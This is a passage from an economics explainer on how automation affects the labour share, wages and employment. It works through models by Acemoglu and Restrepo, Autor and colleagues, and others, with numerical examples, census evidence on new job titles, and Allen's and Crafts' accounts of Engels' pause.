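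So better machines can lower the labour share even if the elasticity between tasks is well below one. If that elasticity is 0.5, they do so whenever switching tasks from workers to machines adds more than 0.5, which brings the total elasticity above one. Most estimates of the total elasticity are below one, which suggests that firms have not had many tasks that slightly better machines would lead them to automate. But estimates from a few years of data may miss switching that takes decades. *Capital-augmenting technical change in the context of untapped automation opportunities* (Jacobs, 2023) studies the case in which firms do have tasks that they would automate if machines were slightly better.

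*Understanding Growth Through Automation* (Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares, 2022) shows that progress in machines always lowers the labour share when it is concentrated in the tasks that firms are about to automate, but does not necessarily lower it when spread across all tasks. When progress is concentrated in this way, the machines that already do other tasks get no better, so there is no productivity effect to offset the displacement.

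In the model of Drozd and colleagues, producing a good requires a fixed amount of every task, so firms can substitute capital for labour only by automating more tasks. They find that for the labour share to stay constant as machines steadily improve and automation spreads, the amount of work that requires machines of a given cost must follow a power law. The output equation is then the Cobb–Douglas function again, but its elasticity of one comes entirely from the reallocation of tasks between workers and machines.

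Drozd and colleagues suggest that information technology may have broken this pattern. A manufacturer can add a chip and some software to a machine and build the rest of it more simply. This saves the most on machines for complex tasks, the ones people still do. If so, recent improvements have been unusually concentrated in tasks where they displace workers. They offer this as a possible explanation for the falling labour share, but support it with anecdotal evidence rather than a measurement.

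### How long better machines take to make up for automation

If machines improve faster than people do, the cost of a task falls faster once it is automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that within individual tasks in the United States, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. They think the main benefit of automation is that it moves work from people to these faster-improving machines. They describe their figures as preliminary.

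A so-so technology, one that saves almost nothing when a firm installs it, may save a lot twenty years later. If the machine's productivity grows 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers doing the task by hand, and wages and rental rates stay the same, the cost of the task falls by about 45 per cent over those twenty years relative to the cost of doing it by hand.

Wages can take years to recover. In the example economy, machines with a productivity of 0.82 in the five new tasks lowered the wage by 7.9 per cent. Suppose all machines then improve by 3 per cent a year, while the capital stock and workers' productivity stay the same. Since machines do 45 per cent of tasks, the wage grows by 1.35 per cent a year and returns to its old level after about six years.

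But without automation, the machines in the original 40 tasks would have improved too, and the wage would have grown by 1.2 per cent a year. Automation adds only 0.15 points to annual wage growth, so the wage takes about 55 years to catch up with the path it would otherwise have followed. New investment would shorten both periods. Better machines in the tasks already automated may account for nearly all of a wage rise that follows automation, so the rise is not evidence that workers have gained from automation.

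### Can deepening balance automation forever?

Machines have taken over tasks for two centuries, yet the labour share was fairly stable for much of that time. One explanation is that deepening, the improvement of machines in tasks already automated, offset the effect of automation. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) show in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* that automation and deepening together can produce steady growth with a constant labour share if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one.

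The reason is visible in the ratio of capital's share to labour's share, which follows from the general output equation:

s_K/s_L = (m/(1−m))^(1/ε) × (γM·K/L)^((ε−1)/ε)

Automation raises m/(1−m), the number of machine tasks for each human task, and so increases capital's share. If ε is below one, the second exponent is negative, so better machines or more of them increase labour's share. The ratio stays constant if:

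growth of m/(1−m) = (1−ε) × growth of γM·K/L

At an elasticity of one, the right-hand side is zero, so any automation lowers the labour share. Above one, better machines also lower the labour share. In both cases, something else, such as new tasks for people, would have to keep the share from falling.

At an elasticity of 0.5, the baseline economy, in which machines do 40 per cent of tasks, could grow like this:

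| Quantity | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Productivity of machines | +1.8% |
| Capital per worker | +1.2% |
| Tasks that firms automate | 0.36 in every hundred |
| Output per worker | +1.2% |
| Wage | +1.2% |
| Rental rate and labour share | none |

A small departure from this balance noticeably changes the labour share. If firms automated 0.45% of tasks each year instead of 0.36%, while machines kept improving and capital kept growing at the same rates, the labour share would fall by about 0.16 percentage points a year. Bastani and colleagues put the historical decline at 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. The theory can therefore explain a decline of this size without a dramatic change in technology, though faster automation may not have been the cause, since slower improvement of machines would have the same effect.

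The required rate of improvement also falls over time. If output per worker keeps growing at 1.2 per cent a year, machines do 70 per cent of tasks after about 115 years, and by then they need to improve by only 0.5 per cent a year to keep the labour share constant. The required rate falls toward zero as m approaches one. Machines that kept improving at 1.8 per cent a year would push the labour share up, unless firms automated faster too.

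In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model the limiting case, in which a machine either can or cannot do a task and never gets better at it. Growth comes from automation, and capital accumulation replaces deepening by making machine tasks cheap and abundant. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the growth rate and the labour share both settle at constant levels. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 0.6 per cent of the remaining tasks each year eventually yields growth of 1.2 per cent.

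Labour keeps a share of income in this model because of Baumol's cost disease. As some tasks become cheap, a growing share of spending goes to those that stay expensive. People do fewer and fewer tasks, but each becomes more valuable. This depends on automation proceeding at the right speed, which Aghion, Jones and Jones assume.

### When the same data improves machines and displaces people

In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the speed of automation depends on how fast machines improve. Whenever a person or machine performs a task, the work produces data that makes machines more productive in that task. For example, a driver's recorded trips help train a self-driving car. Machine productivity in a task is proportional to D^a, where D is the amount of data from the task and a is between zero and one, so each further gain takes more data. Firms use a machine once it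 is cheaper than a person. Data can thus improve machines in tasks already automated and make them cheap enough to use in tasks people still do.

Whether workers gain in the long run depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is at most 1/a, machines eventually do almost every task, and the wage rises at first but then levels off. If it is above 1/a, and tasks differ enough in how well machines can use their data, people keep some tasks and the wage grows without limit. Farboodi and colleagues set a to 0.2 in their simulations, so the threshold is 5. Because a is below one, the threshold is always above one, and the usual estimates of the elasticity fall in the range where the wage levels off.

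This reverses the result from the formulas with a fixed boundary, in which a low elasticity helps workers by raising the value of what they do. Here a low elasticity also keeps the economy performing large amounts of the tasks that machines do badly. People do those tasks, and their work generates data that trains machines to replace them. With a very high elasticity, firms concentrate on the tasks that machines already do well, and data on the others grows too slowly for machines to catch up.

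The wage depends on (1−m)·Y/L, the fraction of tasks that people do multiplied by output per worker. In the balanced example, output per worker grows by 1.2 per cent a year and the fraction of human tasks shrinks by 0.6 per cent, so the wage rises. In the data model, the fraction of human tasks eventually shrinks exactly as fast as output per worker grows, so the two effects cancel and the wage stops growing.

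Competition with machines also explains why the wage stops rising. At the boundary, a worker can earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same task. As data accumulates everywhere, machines in different tasks improve at the same rate in the long run, so this cost stops rising relative to the price of output. A worker who completes a fixed amount of that task per hour then earns an hourly wage that buys a fixed amount of goods.

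The result relies on the strong assumptions that workers never become more productive in the tasks they keep, that no new tasks appear, and that enough data can make a machine better than a person at anything. Farboodi and colleagues also find that the last stages are slow when the capital stock is fixed. The fraction of tasks that people do falls in proportion to t^(−a/(1−a)), where t is time. If a is 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so t must increase sixteenfold for the fraction to halve.

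## New tasks for people

More capital and better machines can raise the wage, but the automated tasks stay automated. New tasks for people change how work is divided between people and machines. In the late nineteenth century, railways replaced stagecoaches and cranes replaced dockers, while people found work as engineers, machinists, conductors and back-office workers, in jobs that had hardly existed before. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *The Race Between Man and Machine*, use these examples to answer the economist Wassily Leontief, who feared that machines would replace workers as they had replaced horses. They argue that people, unlike horses, have an advantage over machines in new and more complex tasks.

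### The reinstatement effect

Each new task in the model replaces the oldest one, which a machine does, so people gain a task and machines lose one. At an elasticity of substitution of one, the labour share is N−I, so it changes by:

ds_L = dN − dI

One new task in every hundred adds one percentage point to the labour share, which cancels the effect of automating one task.

The wage equation, W = (N−I)·Y/L, gives the effect on wages:

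d ln W/dN = 1/(N−I) + [ln(R/γM(N−1)) − ln(W/γL(N))]

The term 1/(N−I) is the reinstatement effect, the rise in labour demand that comes from new tasks. It is as large as the displacement effect but has the opposite sign. People spread out over more tasks, so an extra person adds more to output.

The term in square brackets is the productivity effect, the gap between the cost of doing the old task with a machine and the cost of doing the new task with a person. Firms take up a new task only if it is cheaper than the one it replaces, so this term is positive too. New tasks therefore always raise the wage in this model, whereas automation can lower it.

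### Five new tasks in the example economy

In the example, automation raised I from 0.40 to 0.45 and lowered the wage to 1.095. Suppose five in every hundred tasks are now new, and people are twice as productive in them as in their other tasks. Tasks then run from 0.05 to 1.05. Machines do the first 40 per cent and people do the other 60 per cent, as they did before automation. The higher productivity in the new tasks multiplies the baseline output of 1.960 by a factor of 2^0.05, or 1.035.

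| Stage | Capital | Output | Wage | Rental rate | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 1.960 | 1.176 | 0.784 | 0.60 |
| Just after automation | 1 | 1.990 | 1.095 | 0.896 | 0.55 |
| With new tasks | 1 | 2.029 | 1.218 | 0.812 | 0.60 |
| Rental rate back at its old level | 1.06 | 2.077 | 1.246 | 0.784 | 0.60 |

The new tasks raise the wage by 11 per cent without any additional capital. Output rises by only 2 per cent, so most of the gain comes from labour's larger share of income. With investment alone, capital had to grow by 27 per cent to bring the wage to about the same level, and the labour share remained at 0.55.

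Firms take up all five new tasks only if people are at least 1.5 times as productive in them as in their other work. Otherwise it would be cheaper to keep the old tasks and let machines do them.

New tasks also raise the labour share at other elasticities. At an elasticity of 2, the same five tasks raise it from 53 to 56 per cent. At 0.5, the wage rises so quickly that firms adopt only four of the five, but the share still rises from 60 to 67 per cent. By contrast, more capital and better machines raise the share only when the elasticity is below one.

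### New tasks can reduce investment

New tasks lower the rental rate from 0.896 to 0.812, which makes new machines less profitable. Capital then has to grow by only 6 per cent, instead of 27 per cent, to bring the rental rate back to its old level. The effects of new tasks and investment therefore do not simply add up. In the example, workers still end with a higher wage, 1.246 compared with 1.220 when investment was the only offset.

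Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, finds a sharper conflict between creating new tasks and accumulating capital. His simulated households spend 85 per cent of their labour income but only 35 per cent of their capital income. The labour share settles at about 40 per cent without new tasks and at about 60 per cent if new tasks balance automation. At those spending rates, a rise from 40 to 60 per cent would cut saving from 45 to 35 per cent of income. The economy then accumulates less capital and produces less.

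Two assumptions produce this result. Wossnig assumes that people are no more productive in the new tasks than machines were in the tasks being replaced, so the new tasks do not raise productivity to make up for the lost capital. He also assumes that owners of capital are the main savers. In the model of Sachs and Kotlikoff, where only young workers save, moving income towards labour would increase saving instead.

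### How cheap labour redirects research

The example assumes that new tasks appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why they appear, using a model of research published in 2018. A fixed number of scientists work either on automation or on new tasks, depending on which pays better. Automating a task is profitable when labour is expensive relative to machines, and creating a new one is profitable when labour is cheap. Inventors must compensate the owner of the technology they replace, so their profit depends on how much their invention lowers costs.

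After a burst of automation, the next task to automate is one that people do relatively well, so using a machine for it saves less money. To estimate the size of this effect with the paper's formulas, suppose there are a hundred tasks and people are 2 per cent more productive in each one than in the one before. Suppose also that the elasticity is one and that a machine is initially a third cheaper than a person at the boundary. Capital adjusts until the rental rate returns to its old level.

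| Share of tasks that people do | Saving from automating the next task | Saving from the next new task |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 55% |
| 55% | 29% | 53% |

If growth is slow and each unit of a task needs a fixed amount of the inventor's product, profits from automation fall by 14 per cent and profits from new tasks fall by 6 per cent. New tasks become less profitable because the wage rises as capital accumulates. But profits from automation fall more, so scientists switch to new tasks until people again do 60 per cent of the work.

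Once the economy is back in balance, automation and new tasks advance at the same speed and the labour share is constant. If each advances by 0.6 per cent of tasks a year, wages and output per worker grow by 1.2 per cent a year. Machines never improve in this model, and growth comes from people moving into tasks where they produce more. The balance therefore does not require an elasticity below one, whereas it did when deepening offset automation.

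The recovery is complete only if the burst of automation was temporary. If scientists become permanently better at automating, research still shifts towards new tasks, but the labour share settles at a lower level. With the numbers above, a 10 per cent improvement permanently lowers the share from 60 to 55 per cent.

### When research does not restore the balance

Very cheap capital removes the incentive to create new tasks for people. In the long run, the rental rate of capital must cover depreciation and the return that savers require. If each unit of capital in a fully automated economy could produce more than that, people could keep accumulating machines forever. Wages would then be so high relative to the cost of machines that creating new tasks for people would be unprofitable, and machines would eventually do every task.

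If depreciation is 10 per cent a year and savers require a 5 per cent return, full automation is possible when machines worth less than 6.7 years of output could produce everything without people. The actual ratio of capital to output does not show whether an economy meets this condition, because people still do much of the work.

The balance also depends on how patents work. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider a version in which inventors pay nothing to the owner of the technology they replace, as is common in models of growth. An inventor then earns all the revenue from a task, however little the invention saves, so smaller savings no longer discourage automation in the same way. Automation can encourage more automation, because each automated task lasts longer before a new task replaces it. Unless automation gets harder as it approaches the newest tasks, the economy moves towards full automation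 or none.

This makes the self-correction less secure than in the main model. Real inventors do not generally compensate everyone whose product they make obsolete. However, newer tasks may well be harder to automate.

### Why firms may automate too much

There can be too much automation even when the balance between automation and new tasks is stable. Suppose a worker earns £20 an hour but could produce only £15 an hour in the next-best job. A firm saves £2 an hour by using a machine that does the same work for £18, but society loses £3 because the machine costs more than the worker can produce elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that such gaps between wages and what workers could produce elsewhere also distort research. Inventors profit from replacing the £20 worker, but they do not receive the full benefit of creating a new task that brings people into better-paid work.

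Taxes can have the same effect when they are higher on labour than on capital, as they are in the European Union. If a firm pays €100 for a task and €37 of that goes in tax, it will switch to an untaxed machine that costs €90, even though the worker receives only €63.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find that a government has no reason to interfere with automation if it taxes labour and capital optimally, because market prices then reflect the social value of both. But a tax system biased against labour can lead firms to automate too much.

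The direction of AI research is also a concern. In a World Economic Forum article, Acemoglu and Restrepo say that a few large technology companies account for most investment in AI research and have business models closely linked to automation. They add that governments subsidise machines through tax breaks, accelerated amortisation and interest deductions.

IZA, a labour economics institute, adds that inventors ignore the benefits their technology brings to other firms and any social value of employment not counted in GDP. The benefits to other firms are a weaker argument for a bias, because automation brings them too. Ignoring them would hold back new tasks in particular only if new tasks brought larger benefits than automation does. Acemoglu and Restrepo concede, in a passage that MIT Sloan quotes, that they "currently lack definitive evidence" that AI research is going in the wrong direction.

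### Counting new job titles

Economists cannot observe N directly, so they use new job titles as evidence of new work. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of about 35,000 occupational titles, which its staff use to classify the jobs people write on census forms. When enough people report a job that fits no existing title, the bureau can add one. It added "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000, "Sommelier" in 2010 and "Cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

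In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of this index and removed job titles that were only rewordings of old ones. They estimate that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent for professionals and 46 per cent for production workers.

These figures are rough because the census did not publish how many people held each title. If a tenth of the titles in an occupation were new, the method counted a tenth of its workers as doing new work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, avoid this assumption by using what individuals wrote on their forms. They find that 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011–2023 had titles added since 1970, whereas the older method gives about a third.

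The 60 per cent figure is therefore probably also too high. Reducing it in the same proportion would give about a third, but the correction should be smaller over the longer period because older titles have had more time to attract workers. The newer method may also miss some new work, since it counts a job as new only when its wording closely matches a new title.

Nor do the counts settle whether new work is appearing more slowly than it used to. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports decade-by-decade figures from the data behind *New Frontiers*, alongside those of the economist Jeffrey Lin, who pioneered the method in 2011:

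| Census year | Share of work in newly added titles | Lin's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 9.7% | – |
| 1950 | 26.7% | – |
| 1980 | – | 8.5% |
| 1990 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| 2000 | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| 2018 | 9.9% | – |

The last row covers 18 years, while the others cover about ten. Between 1990 and 2000, one series triples and the other halves, partly because the Census Bureau made few updates to the index in 1990. Autor and colleagues attribute this to the Bureau's priorities rather than to a lack of new work. The Bureau also reorganised the index in 1950, which inflates that year's figure.

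A job title can also appear long after people start doing the work. Restaurants employed sommeliers well before 2010, but too few for the bureau to list them separately. People can also take on new tasks without changing their title, as bank tellers did when they began selling loans.

### Which inventions create new work

Occupations with many new titles tend to grow faster. The United States added roughly 50 million jobs between 1980 and 2015, and Acemoglu and Restrepo associate about 60 per cent of them with the faster growth of such occupations. But an occupation may gain titles because it is growing, since the bureau adds a title only once enough people report it.

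To look for causes, Autor and colleagues linked occupations to the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018. They sorted the patents by comparing them with two descriptions of each occupation:

- Job titles describe what an occupation produces. Patents with similar wording count as augmentation, which means that they improve or extend its products. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matches the occupation that includes nail technicians.
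- Official task descriptions say what workers do. Patents with similar wording count as automation. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matches mail handlers.

A patent can be classed as augmentation, automation, both or neither, and occupations with many patents of one kind usually have many of the other. Even so, augmentation patents predicted where new job titles appeared, and automation patents did not. Employment and total wages grew in occupations more exposed to augmentation and shrank in those more exposed to automation.

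Inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing, so Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents to predict the flow of related patents two decades later. The results pointed in the same direction, which makes it less likely that growth in an occupation caused the inventions. However, a breakthrough could still have come in a field that people already expected to grow.

The creation of new tasks depends on demand as well as on scientists responding to cheap labour. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new job titles in the affected occupations, while changes in the population's age structure sped it up in others, including personal services.

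The study also does not confirm that automation leads to new tasks. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, lower labour costs should eventually encourage new tasks somewhere in the economy. Autor and colleagues find no such response within the occupations that automation affects, but a comparison between occupations would miss new work that appears elsewhere.

For the same reason, their results do not give the net effect on employment. An occupation that gains workers may take them from others, leaving the total unchanged. The census index cannot be used to measure the net effect either, because the bureau does not systematically remove obsolete titles. The patent measures rank occupations by exposure but are too imprecise to add up the jobs gained and lost. Autor and colleagues see signs that the harm from automation has grown since 1980 while the benefit from augmentation has not, but they do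 not draw a definite conclusion.

### Who does new work and what it pays

Workers who lose tasks to machines may not be the ones who get the new tasks. In the 2026 study, Autor and colleagues find that people under 30 are the most likely to do new work and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. Workers with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than high-school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county.

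In 1950, more than four in ten people in new work had middle-wage production, clerical or administrative jobs, whereas now more than four in ten are professionals or managers. New work for people without a degree has moved towards health and personal services. According to MIT's *What makes new work different from more work?*, these jobs tend to be less specialised and pay less than the earlier production and office jobs.

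On average, people in new work earn about 17 per cent more than others, but most of this gap arises because new work is concentrated in well-paid occupations. Among similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium is only 1.8 per cent. It is larger for titles linked to new technology, and it is smaller for older titles:

| When the title was added | Linked to technology | Other new titles |
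|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | about 0% | −1.3% |
| 1980–2000 | +3.9% | +0.9% |
| 2000–2018 | +9.1% | +3.0% |

Autor and colleagues interpret the pay premium for new work as a reward for scarce expertise, which fades as more people acquire it. Falling demand for ageing skills could produce the same pattern, and their data cannot separate the two explanations. People who choose new work may also be more capable and would have earned more anyway. Records that follow individuals from 1940 to 1950 reduce this concern somewhat, because people who did new work in 1940 still earned more ten years later than others who had similar jobs and earnings in 1940.

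How new tasks affect inequality depends on whether expertise spreads. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that skilled workers do new tasks first and that less skilled workers learn them over time. If the less skilled eventually become equally productive in these tasks, new tasks widen the wage gap at first but narrow it in the long run. If they never fully catch up, the gap grows without limit. The fading premium fits better with the less skilled catching up, but it is measured among workers in the same occupation, so it does not show whether less skilled workers can enter the professions where much of the new work now appears.

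### New work in wartime factory towns

During the Second World War, the American government financed large factories for military production. Autor and colleagues compared counties that received a plant worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not. The two groups had the same share of employment in new work in 1940. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and the difference was about twice as large within manufacturing. Nearly all the additional new work was linked to technology.

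Workers who already lived in these counties in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be in new work ten years later than comparable workers elsewhere.

This is the clearest evidence that demand can cause new work, because the difference appeared only after the government built the plants. The effect is small, however. New work made up 7.2 per cent of national employment in 1950, so the plants increased it by about a twentieth. An earlier study found that the plants raised the lifetime earnings of men born in these counties by 2.5 per cent, but Autor and colleagues calculate that new work can explain only part of that gain. Most of it seems to have come from growth in existing kinds of well-paid factory jobs.

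## Why higher wages need not mean more jobs

So far the example economy has always had one unit of labour, so a change in demand for labour could affect only the wage. Real workers can change their hours, retire early or stop looking for a job, and some who want work cannot find it. Capital accumulation and better machines may therefore protect pay but not employment.

### When people work more for higher pay

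Restrepo assumes that labour supply rises with the wage at a constant elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, people work 0.5 per cent more when the wage rises by 1 per cent.

Suppose machines again take over five more tasks in every hundred while the capital stock is fixed. The wage is then 1.095 × L^(−0.45), which rises as people work less because labour becomes more valuable. Combined with the supply rule, this means automation lowers the wage by 5.7 per cent and employment by 2.9 per cent. The wage falls by less than the earlier 6.9 per cent because some people choose to work less.

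Once investment has brought the rental rate back to its old level, the wage is 3.8 per cent higher than before automation, regardless of how much people work. Employment is then 1.9 per cent higher. Capital has to grow by 30 per cent instead of 27 because the additional workers need machines too.

Under this rule, a higher wage always means more work. But the rule leaves out income from capital, and people often want more leisure as they grow richer.

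### Why employment can depend on the labour share alone

Suppose one household represents everyone in the economy, owns all the capital and has the utility function:

utility = ln C − v(L)

Here C is consumption and v(L) is the burden of working L hours, which grows faster as hours increase. An extra hour earns W, and an extra unit of consumption adds 1/C to utility. The household therefore works until the burden of one more hour equals what the hour buys:

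v′(L) = W/C

If the household consumes everything the economy produces, C equals Y. Multiplying both sides by L gives:

L·v′(L) = W·L/Y = labour share

The left-hand side depends only on L and rises with it, so employment rises and falls with the labour share, regardless of the level of the wage. If the wage and total income both double, an extra hour of work buys twice as much, but each unit is worth half as much to a household that already consumes twice as much.

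Acemoglu and Restrepo use this mechanism in their 2017 paper. Automation raises output per worker by more than it raises the wage, so the wish for more leisure outweighs the incentive of higher pay. New tasks raise the wage by more than they raise output per worker, so people choose to work more.

If v′(L) is proportional to L², the supply elasticity stays at 0.5 when consumption is unchanged, and employment is proportional to the cube root of the labour share. When the share falls from 0.60 to 0.55, employment falls by 2.9 per cent.

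| Stage | Wage | Employment, no income effect | Employment, log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after automation | −5.7% | −2.9% | −2.9% |
| Capital has adjusted | +3.8% | +1.9% | −2.9% |
| Five new tasks, capital has adjusted | +5.9% | +2.9% | 0.0% |

All changes are relative to the economy before automation. The first row is the same under both rules because output has barely changed at that stage, so people are no richer. In the second row, investment has made them richer, and they take part of the gain as leisure.

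Better machines in tasks already automated have the same effect as more capital. If the elasticity of substitution is one, they could double the wage without anyone working more hours. Only new tasks restore the labour share and therefore employment.

### What changes the result

The exact result needs log utility. A more general version has a parameter σ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. It is the same parameter that Moll and colleagues set at 2. Employment then follows:

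L^(2+σ) ∝ W^(1−σ) × (labour share)^σ

Setting σ to zero gives the supply rule without income effects, and setting it to one gives the log case. In the example, once capital has adjusted, employment is higher than before automation only if σ is below about 0.3, and at σ = 2 it is 5.1 per cent lower. When σ is above one, even capital accumulation and deepening reduce employment while raising wages. With σ = 2 and a constant labour share, people would work 16 per cent less each time the wage doubled.

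Acemoglu and Restrepo chose preferences under which hours worked stay constant as an economy grows steadily. They acknowledge their exact results depend on this choice, but expect that automation would tend to reduce employment under other preferences too.

Employment depends as much on who owns the capital as on preferences. If workers receive no capital income, they consume W·L, and under log utility the condition becomes L·v′(L) = 1. The wage drops out, so automation leaves employment unchanged. If workers do receive capital income, they can afford to work less, and employment falls further the larger their share. When they own a quarter of the capital, it falls by 1.1 per cent.

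The derivation also leaves out saving. In the long run some output goes to replacing worn-out machines, so the relevant share is labour's share of the output left to consume. If replacement accounts for two-thirds of the rental rate, the fall in employment in the example shrinks from 2.9 to 1.3 per cent. While people are still building up the capital stock, they consume less and work more than they will in the long run.

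Finally, the elasticity of substitution between tasks determines what investment does to the labour share. The next table again assumes log utility and no saving:

| Elasticity of substitution | Employment just after automation | Employment after capital has adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.2% | −1.9% |
| 1 | −2.9% | −2.9% |
| 2 | −1.7% | −3.5% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, investment reverses more than half of the loss of work. At 2, it doubles the loss.

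A fall in employment of this kind is not necessarily bad, because the household chooses it. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok treats 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week as the same reduction in work, and recommends more public holidays. The total reduction is the same, but unemployment concentrates it on people who lose their whole wage. To share it more widely, employers and governments would have to arrange for people who keep their jobs to work less.

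Employment also depends on many things outside the theory. According to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), the share of working-age people with jobs in the mostly rich countries of the OECD keeps reaching new records. Yet the labour share has declined in recent decades. These trends do not refute the mechanism, since other factors, such as how many women take paid work, also affect employment rates. But they make it unlikely that the labour share has been the main influence on employment.

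### When people cannot move to the new jobs

Some people without work would take a job at the going wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that their labour supply equation can also describe an economy in which people are not free to choose their hours, as long as employment rises when wages rise relative to capital income. The equation does not describe how long people who lose a job take to find another.

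Faster automation leaves more people between jobs at once, as a rough calculation shows. In the example, people lose 5 of their 60 tasks, or 8.3 per cent of their work. Suppose this displaces 8.3 per cent of workers, each of whom needs a year to find a new job. If the change takes 25 years, about 0.3 per cent of the workforce is between jobs at any time because of automation. If it takes five years, the figure is 1.7 per cent. If the displaced workers also need a year to retrain, both figures double.

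Searching longer does not help people whose skills no employer wants. In Restrepo's model, groups whose wages fall also work less. In the earlier case, carers' wages rise by 10 per cent and clerks' wages fall by 3.3 per cent. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, carers work 4.9 per cent more and clerks 1.7 per cent less. National employment could therefore grow while former clerks remain out of work.

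When wages cannot fall, automation that would have lowered pay reduces employment instead. Suppose union contracts or a minimum wage hold the wage at 1.176 in the newly automated economy. With fixed capital, firms then hire only 0.85 units of labour, leaving 15 per cent of the workforce unemployed. At that wage, each 1 per cent increase in capital raises employment by 1 per cent, so full employment returns once capital has grown by 17 per cent. This takes about eight years at the earlier pace of 2 extra percentage points a year.

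### Losing well-paid jobs

Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, so people who lose them can find new work and still be worse off. Economists call the difference in pay a rent. It may come from union bargaining, licensing rules, or employers who pay extra to motivate staff. Higher pay for scarce skills or unpleasant conditions is not a rent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs with high rents, since replacing an expensive worker saves more. If a group of workers cannot compete for other groups' tasks, its average wage changes by:

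(1/ε) × output growth − (1/ε) × δ − (μ_A/μ − 1) × δ

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, δ is the fraction of the group's work that machines take over, μ_A is average pay in the lost jobs relative to pay in jobs without rents, and μ is the same ratio for all the group's jobs. The first two terms are the productivity and displacement effects, and the third is the loss of rents. If the group loses 8.3 per cent of its work and the lost jobs paid 35 per cent more than the group's average, the loss of rents lowers the group's wage by a further 2.9 per cent.

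When workers can move into other groups' tasks, those groups share the displacement effect, but only the workers who held the good jobs bear the loss of rents.

Rents can also eliminate the productivity effect, as in the earlier example of an £18 machine that replaced a worker paid £20. With a premium of 35 per cent, a machine has to cut the cost of a task by more than about 26 per cent before the economy gains anything, and a so-so technology can easily save less than that.

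Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for lost rents by comparing American workers of similar age, education and background between 1980 and 2016. In groups exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles of each group's pay distribution. The theory predicts this pattern, because the people at the bottom had no rents to lose and some jobs at the very top could not be automated. Workers in these groups also moved out of industries and occupations that paid unusually well or that people rarely quit.

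On average, the jobs lost to automation had paid about 35 per cent more than workers could earn elsewhere. The loss of this extra pay, known as rent, explains a fifth of the decline in exposed groups' relative wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 per cent over the period, but that the lost rents cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of this gain.

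That last estimate relies on the theory more than the wage patterns do. It assumes that rents do not shrink enough to save the jobs. If employers and unions bargained over the number of jobs as well as pay, they could keep employment at an efficient level, and the argument that some automation is wasteful would fail. Rents are also hard to distinguish from unmeasured skill, although the results hold up under several measures.

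The model has full employment throughout, so automation can make jobs worse but not fewer. Deepening is much safer in this respect, because a better automatic drill displaces no one from a well-paid job. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that deepening has no direct effect of this kind on productivity.

### Engels' pause

Britain's early industrialisation is the usual example of workers waiting a long time for their share of the gains. Friedrich Engels described the poverty of factory towns in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). Allen's paper *Engels' pause* (2009) gave its name to the period when output per worker grew but wages hardly did. Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

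Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New technology made investment more profitable, and the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for new machines, buildings and houses had to come from capitalists, who saved about 20 per cent of their profits, and landlords, who saved about 14 per cent of their rents. His figures imply that capital per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, then by about 1.1 per cent a year until 1860. Wages began to keep up with output once investment had supplied the capital that the new technology required.

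As in the example economy, investment eventually raises the wage, but the initial shock is different. In Allen's model, technology makes workers more productive without taking over any of their tasks. Wages stagnate because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (ε) is only about 0.2. If capital's share (s_K) is 0.3 and the capital stock is fixed, a 1 per cent rise in labour's productivity lowers the wage by 0.5 per cent, by the standard formula 1 − s_K/ε. The pause can therefore show how much wages depend on investment, but it doesn't show that automation caused the pause.

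Allen's model matches the timing of the change in wages well, even though he did not build that timing into it. But he set its parameters to match a fall in labour's share of income between 1770 and 1860, so if that share did not fall, the model explains a change that did not happen.

Crafts (2020) makes this objection in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. He distinguishes two kinds of real wage. The consumption wage is money pay divided by the cost of living, and measures what workers can buy. The product wage is money pay divided by the price of what the economy produces, and measures what labour costs employers. The two diverged because exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper while workers spent their pay on other things. By 1840, output per worker was 44 per cent above its 1770 level, the product wage 40 per cent and the consumption wage only 27 per cent.

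Labour's share of income depends on the product wage, and the revised figures look very different from Allen's:

| Year | Labour share, Allen | Labour share, Crafts |
|---|---|---|
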